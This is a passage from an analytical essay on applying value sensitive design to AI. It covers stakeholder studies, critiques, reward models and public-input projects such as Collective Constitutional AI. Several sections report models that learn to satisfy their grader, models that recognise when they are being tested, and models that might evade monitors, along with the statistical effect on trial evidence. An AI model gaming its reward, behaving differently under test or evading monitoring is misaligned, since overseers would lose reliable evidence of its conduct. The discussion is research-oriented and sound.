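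The researchers measured the tool's effect by comparing editors' contributions to a project in the week before and the week after. Among experienced newcomers, edits fell by 19% for those whom organisers invited and by 62% for suitable candidates who received no invitation. The invited editors did not appear to contribute less elsewhere on Wikipedia. Beginners showed no detectable benefit from an invitation, and a standard invitation from the researchers had no detectable effect on either group.

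Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between 19% and 62% may overstate the effect of the invitations, because organisers chose whom to invite and may have picked people who would have stayed anyway. If this selection explained the whole gap, the experienced candidates whom organisers passed over should have done about 20 percentage points worse than the comparison group, on a rough calculation. They did 5 points worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28 points worse to 19 points better, so the data fit either explanation.

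The study also did not compare its tool with one built in the ordinary way, so it cannot show that asking stakeholders produced a better tool. The researchers took newcomers' values from earlier research rather than a new survey. They wrote the ranking formulas by hand, so they could build in separate treatment for beginners and know it would remain. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* therefore leaves open whether a trained model would preserve the values that stakeholders express. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) later applied the approach to machine learning on Wikipedia and empirically studied what stakeholders value in such systems.

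*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), which concerns algorithms that assign students to schools, cites the recruitment tool as a warning that designers may struggle to predict whether a technology will support a value in practice, even when stakeholders agree on the value and the technology supports it in theory. The researchers designed the tool's rankings to help beginners, but only experienced newcomers contributed more.

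### What people value and what they should value

Manders-Huits (2011), in *What Values in Design?*, objects that what people value does not establish what they should value, which philosophers call the is-ought gap. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists this gap as one of the three most prominent challenges for VSD. The other two are that the method tends to obscure practitioners' own voice and that it lacks a justification for trading one value against another. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* also finds VSD poorly equipped to distinguish defensible ethical values from users' preferences.

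Suppose that many of the 60 people who favour design A believe that someone who is suicidal has no claim to privacy. Interviews could show that this belief is common, but not that it is right. VSD does not commit to an ethical theory that could settle the matter. Cociancig and Heuer report that its founders justify this by saying that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement" anyway.

Manders-Huits proposes adding an ethical theory to value sensitive design. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes how van Wynsberghe did this for healthcare robots, using an ethics of care built on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. A chatbot team could then ask whether alerting a relative is a competent response to the user's needs, regardless of how stakeholders voted. But someone has to choose the theory, and stakeholders who reject it may reasonably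 ask why it should override their views.

The objection applies at least as strongly to preference learning. A reward model predicts what raters will choose, and developers then use that prediction in training as a guide to what the chatbot should say. Even a perfect prediction would not show that the raters were right. Gabriel's normative question arises when developers recruit raters, write their instructions or discard some of their answers, since they can exercise moral judgement in these choices. But the raters' comparisons reveal little that developers could challenge. A designer who reads in a transcript that suicidal people have no claim to privacy can challenge that view, as van de Poel says designers should, but a developer who sees only 60 votes against 40 does not know that anyone holds it.

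### When the system learns something else

Even if the team finds an objective that everyone can defend, the chatbot may learn something else that earned the same reward in training, as in the earlier example of a model that reacts only to the word "suicide".

Tzeng and Dignum describe a similar difficulty for systems that learn values from data. Developers struggle to ensure that the learned behaviour reflects particular values, and a model can produce output that resembles a person's without meeting people's expectations. Developers also test systems using scenarios and measures fixed in advance, but real use is less predictable. Tzeng and Dignum report no experiment of their own, so they do not show how often systems pass their tests and then fail in use.

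The experiment covers only one run of one model, with no safety training, so it shows what reinforcement learning can produce, not how often finished products behave this way. The result is still a problem for VSD as well as for reward models. If a chatbot has learned to satisfy its grader, better interviews will improve the objective but may not change what the chatbot pursues. Stakeholders who try a prototype might not notice, since the chatbot could behave well whenever what its users want also appears to satisfy its grader. The Wikipedia researchers did not face this difficulty, because their formulas were not trained and so could not pick up a different goal.

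### How alignment researchers see VSD

VSD has a small place in recent writing on value alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews 172 papers published up to November 2023. It found no research explicitly aimed at improving how people express their values, goals or preferences, although VSD researchers have worked on this since the 1990s. Part of the gap is probably due to the search, which covered only papers that the Scopus database classed as computer science. The review also found that alignment researchers mainly consider developers and users as stakeholders, which leaves out many of the people VSD calls indirect stakeholders.

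The alignment papers were also short of evidence. Most tested their methods with simulations or theoretical proofs. In one simulation, an agent learned to put a bag of rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it into another agent's path. The reviewers note that such a test has an obviously correct answer, so it shows little about cases where people's values differ. They found only two studies in which people explored parts of a system or interacted with it to assess alignment.

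Tzeng and Dignum cite VSD as one way of identifying values, alongside cross-cultural research in psychology and software that extracts values from text. They don't discuss its techniques for resolving conflicts or testing prototypes. Arzberger and colleagues distinguish their work from interviews and workshops held during development, because they want people to be able to raise values while using a system. In their study, 12 people who used language models as research assistants kept diaries of responses that didn't fit the situation, then discussed the entries in four workshops. Participants mostly reported unexpected answers and breakdowns in the task or the social exchange, and fewer abstract ethical violations. The sample was small and came from the researchers' academic networks, but the findings suggest that some of what matters to people would be hard to elicit before they have used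 the system.

The 2025 review calls for case studies of how designers have embedded values in autonomous agents through methods such as VSD, and of how this relates to value alignment. Liao and Muller had already suggested a way to connect the two. Researchers would first use open-ended stories to learn which values are at stake, then narrow the stories into specific scenarios and collect choices that a system could learn from. They also proposed using such studies to fill gaps in reward functions.

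In the chatbot example, the team might learn from interviews that the 15 objectors fear a violent relative. It could then write some comparisons in which the relative is dangerous and others in which the relative is supportive, so that the reward model learns to score an alert differently in each case. After training, the team could ask the same people to judge the chatbot's replies.

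## Can value sensitive design work for general-purpose and advanced AI?

A VSD team building a mental health chatbot knows roughly who will use it and why, and can ask some of those people to try it before release. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder job because people can put the model to many uses nobody chose in advance. Almost anyone could be a stakeholder, and there is no single setting in which to interpret a value. The model may also behave differently in a trial if it recognises the trial as a test. Interviewing more people would help developers cover the range of stakeholders. It would help somewhat with the lack of a single setting, and hardly at all with a model that recognises tests.

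### When almost anyone could be a stakeholder

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that VSD's indirect stakeholders could in theory include every human on the planet. VSD researchers therefore concentrate on "key" stakeholders, but leave designers to decide who counts as key. Ajmani and colleagues examine the definition of a stakeholder by imagining software that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend and asking whether various people would count as its stakeholders.

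A judge who uses the software counts as a stakeholder, and so does the owner of a for-profit prison, who earns more if the software overestimates the risk and courts lock more people up. Ajmani and colleagues expect most people to object to giving the owner a say in the design, but the definition of a stakeholder doesn't exclude purely financial interests.

A legislator may not count as a stakeholder at all, since she neither uses the software nor is affected by it. Voters might punish her for its failures, but not if she holds her seat for life. She might end up in court herself one day, but so might anyone, and that reasoning would make a corrupt legislator a more central stakeholder than an honest one. To avoid such objections, Ajmani and colleagues imagine an alien whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected to make policy. It lives light years away and nothing on Earth can affect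 it, so it is not a stakeholder, despite its mandate.

They try two solutions. The first, borrowed from organisation studies, counts only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner and includes the alien. The second keeps VSD's definition but uses critical race theory to prioritise systemically marginalised people, so a previously convicted person from a racial minority would take precedence over the prison owner.

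The prison owner is a stronger counterexample to the definition than the legislator. Ajmani and colleagues take VSD to imply that designers should value someone's perspective only if that person is a stakeholder. Practitioners don't have to accept this, and could consult a legislator simply because she knows the law.

Neither repair is easy to apply to a general-purpose model. Ajmani and colleagues exclude the prison owner partly because he is not a paying client, so he would be included if he bought the software. By the same rule, every subscriber to a general-purpose model would count, while everyone else would count only through a moral obligation that somebody still has to define. Giving priority to marginalised people is easier in sentencing, where designers can find out which groups the courts have treated badly, than across all the uses of a chatbot.

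Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, suggest asking whose knowledge a project needs as well as whom it affects. For the environmental effects of generative AI, a stakeholder analysis might identify people who live near data centres, and they would also look for people trained to calculate carbon emissions. This could help a developer choose a manageable group for a particular question, although Kahn and Kohli do not say how many experts are enough or who decides.

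### Values without a single setting

Kahn and Kohli also describe a study in rural Togo, where the government had used mobile phone records and machine learning to decide who was eligible for cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. People had much more to say once the researchers explained the data with pictures and stories and asked how they would feel if a spouse, their village or the government saw it. The villagers worried about what people close to them might learn, while specialists had worried about surveillance, consent and re-identification.

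The Togo study, which did not concern generative AI, suggests a problem with asking the public which values a general-purpose model should have. Many people may have no useful answer until someone describes a situation. A developer can describe situations, but must choose a few from an enormous range, and the choice will influence which values people mention.

A rule that works in one setting can also cause problems in another. Lad, Conwill and Scheirer (2026), in *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?*, derived five design patterns for language models from Catholic social teaching and interviewed 13 people with technical backgrounds about them. Twelve thought the most popular pattern, "Rights Reinforcement", would do more good than harm. But one participant noted that a police investigator may need to discuss dark situations that a chatbot would normally discourage people from thinking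 about. Another worried that using English data to improve answers in other languages would bring American culture into those answers.

Lad and colleagues conclude that smaller models specialised for particular uses would be more desirable than today's general ones. They base this on their interpretation of several themes in the interviews, without a direct comparison. The participants were volunteers recruited by word of mouth and through university channels. They judged descriptions of the patterns, which the researchers had not yet built.

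### Prototypes that recognise a test

A VSD team learns little from trying out a prototype with stakeholders if the system behaves differently whenever it recognises that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. In one exchange it told them, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

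The issue also arises with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published in September, refers to findings on "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested. Six days later, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests. It wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and asked readers to interpret the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limitations of its monitoring.

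A model may recognise a test and still behave as it always does, but the test alone can't show whether this is so. Suppose stakeholders hold 300 trial conversations with the mental health chatbot and see no harmful reply. If the trials resemble real use, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of real conversations would produce one. But if the model recognises 90% of the trials and always behaves well in those, only about 30 conversations provide evidence about real use, and the same result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. If the model recognises every trial, the team learns nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

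Making a trial safer may make it easier for a model to distinguish from real use. The prepared scenarios for Zenny, the depression chatbot, protected participants but made the conversations less like those someone might have alone at night. Monitoring after release, which Umbrello and van de Poel recommend, would capture real conversations. But for this chatbot it would mean inspecting messages that users may have wanted to keep private, and it would work less well if the model could evade the monitor.

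### What VSD studies of language models could change

Cociancig and Heuer found only one study that mentioned generative AI, but researchers have since applied VSD to language models in several ways. Findings from this later work could affect the application people use, the system prompt (standing instructions that developers give a model before a conversation), or the model itself.

Yoo and colleagues worked on the application, writing messages that defined Zenny's role without retraining the underlying model. They also turned their participants' values into a checklist for reducing harm. A company could use the checklist to change what a mental health chatbot stores or how it handles a crisis, but the quality of the chatbot's replies would still depend on the underlying model.

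In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an application should use AI at all. They interviewed eight Korean Christians before and after a two-week period in which the participants kept diaries of their prayers. They identified four values: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then drew up four imaginary AI systems to assist prayer and showed them to 21 Korean Christians.

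Authenticity mattered most to participants, who often described it as a feeling of genuine connection to God. Many felt that the mere presence of AI reduced it, particularly when the system led too much. Kwon and colleagues therefore argue that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice. They did not aim to generalize to all believers, and participants disagreed even about details. One found that typing out a prayer helped reflection, while another found it tedious. The maker of a prayer app can respond by leaving AI out of some activities. The developer of a general-purpose model has no equivalent option, short of having the model refuse to help anyone with prayer.

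In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts, mostly from public repositories, and sorted their contents into seven topics, including the AI's role, communication style and safety. They then surveyed 109 people, using VSD's list of thirteen values. Privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability ranked highest. Of the respondents, 89% wanted at least some transparency about system prompts, although 73% considered the security risks of publishing them a valid concern. While 79% wanted some control, only 8% wanted to edit the prompts without restriction, and more preferred to set preferences or choose from ready-made options.

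Since the researchers supplied the values, the survey could show how respondents ranked them but was unlikely to uncover new ones. The respondents were also experienced, with about 91% using AI at least weekly, and the researchers did not seek out people affected by other people's chatbots. Even so, system prompts suit VSD in one respect. A developer can rewrite one in minutes, so going back to stakeholders and revising the design, which VSD projects seldom report doing, would take little effort. Such easy rewriting can also make the design unstable. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI added and removed instructions about political incorrectness in its Grok chatbot's prompt within a week.

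| Layer | Who controls it | What stakeholders could influence | What they could not change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The company that builds the product | Features, data storage, human help, whether to use AI | Behaviour fixed by the model's developer |
| System prompt | The model's developer and companies building on the model | Role, tone, topics to avoid, crisis instructions | What the company stores; what the model learned in training |
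| Model | The model's developer | Default behaviour across many products | Needs specific to one setting |

Privacy shows why the layer matters. Survey respondents put it among their top values for system prompts, but a prompt can only affect how the model treats personal information in its replies, not whether the company keeps a copy of the conversation.

Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, sought public input on the model itself. In 2023, about 1,000 American adults used an online platform to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned statements with broad support across opinion groups into a "constitution", and Anthropic trained a model to follow it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) compared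 this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

In its 2025 work on "collective alignment", OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies to contentious prompts. It then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised parts of it in response to the disagreements.

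Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's project both keep VSD's empirical investigation, since they ask people what they want and use the answers. They largely drop stakeholder analysis. For example, a sample of the general public may include relatives of people with depression, but nobody asks them about alerts from a mental health chatbot. Collective Constitutional AI also favoured broadly supported statements, which filtered out many of the contentious ones a VSD team would examine for value tensions. The organisers then assessed the trained model with standard tests instead of taking it back to the people who had proposed the rules.

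### Does VSD belong at the application layer?

One response to these difficulties is to apply VSD to the products people build with a general-purpose model, rather than to the model itself. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) support a version of this in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. They argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose. They propose concentrating participation on particular applications and on a middle layer, the "subfloor", where people in a field such as clinical care or journalism develop shared technical resources, norms and governance. For instance, patients, relatives and clinicians could agree on a set of crisis conversations for testing every mental health chatbot, so that each company would not have to start from scratch.

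This largely restores a manageable set of stakeholders and a setting. It helps less when people use a general-purpose assistant directly. Yoo and colleagues cite evidence that people with mental health concerns already use AI chatbots for support. If someone describes suicidal thoughts to a general assistant, there may be no specialist company involved that could have held the interviews.

An application's designers may also lack the power to act on what they learn. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in Apple's iOS and in blockchains. In 2017, Apple stopped apps from reading the hardware addresses of connected devices, because some apps had used the addresses to work out a user's location without permission. Users gained privacy, but apps that provided network services stopped working. Apple's decision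 left the developers of those apps unable to choose a way of protecting privacy that kept the services working.

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that meaningful VSD is "virtually non-viable" for app developers when the platform's owner sets such terms. That seems too strong even for their own cases, since they accept that an app's developer can always collect less data. A chatbot company likewise decides what to store and whether a human counsellor is available.

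The comparison with AI is closer for the chatbot's replies. Neumann and colleagues explain that a model's developer can set rules that companies building on the model cannot override. Suppose a chatbot team and its stakeholders agree that the chatbot should talk with a suicidal user for a while before mentioning a crisis line. If the model's developer requires the crisis line in the first reply, the agreement has no effect. The developer's rule may be safer, but the VSD project's participants had no say in it.

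A platform owner's power can also help. Apple later let iPhone users approve location access case by case, which affected apps across its system. Jacobs and colleagues infer that if platform owners used VSD themselves, they could spread its results much further than any app developer could. For AI, this is an argument for doing some of this work at the model layer, despite the problems of scale.

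### Can VSD coordinate the development of beneficial AI?

Umbrello (2019), in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, sees VSD as a way for companies, governments and the public to find common ground on AI. He examined 223 written submissions and 57 oral testimonies given to a committee of the UK's House of Lords. He sometimes started from values that contributors named and looked for matching design requirements, and sometimes worked backwards from a requirement to the value behind it. He found 12 values that contributors shared to varying degrees. Transparency had the widest support, appearing in 146 reports, followed by control and data privacy. He identified diversity and inclusivity only by working backwards from requirements.

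Umbrello argues that groups could start from such a list, extend it to stakeholders the committee had missed, and turn the values into design requirements. VSD would also reveal conflicts early enough for designers to address them. The evidence shows that organisations with different interests use overlapping terms. It is weaker evidence that they agree, because some contributors used "transparency" to mean access to source code, while others wanted explanations of particular decisions. Umbrello acknowledges that the sample consisted of experts and did not represent everyone AI affects.

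Umbrello set superintelligence aside to concentrate on existing and near-future systems, so he does not claim that VSD can control a highly advanced AI. He also does not test whether a system would keep the values on the list. He writes that VSD lacks a clear way of embedding values in a design, and that his own study leaves out the technical investigations.

Models that recognise tests create a problem for the value Umbrello's contributors mentioned most. Chris Reed, a law professor whose evidence Umbrello quotes, distinguished explaining a system's decisions in advance from discovering the reasons afterwards by testing it "in the same circumstances". If a model can tell a test from real use, the test does not reproduce those circumstances. Umbrello prefers the first approach and suggests requiring systems to explain their logic and inputs continually. That might help, but developers would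 have to check that the explanations were accurate, and a model could recognise that check as a test too.

Coordination also requires developers to act on an agreement, which may be expensive or slow. Jacobs and colleagues quote Friedman and Hendry's admission that VSD "has not yet explicitly addressed" differences in power among stakeholders. In Umbrello's case, the parliamentary committee that brought the groups together could only make recommendations. An AI company could endorse transparency, take part in every workshop and still keep its system prompts secret. Jacobs and colleagues would give part of the job of monitoring and restraining a dominant platform to competition authorities and public oversight bodies, since a design team cannot do it alone. VSD could help these bodies decide what to demand of AI developers, but they would need legal powers to enforce their demands.
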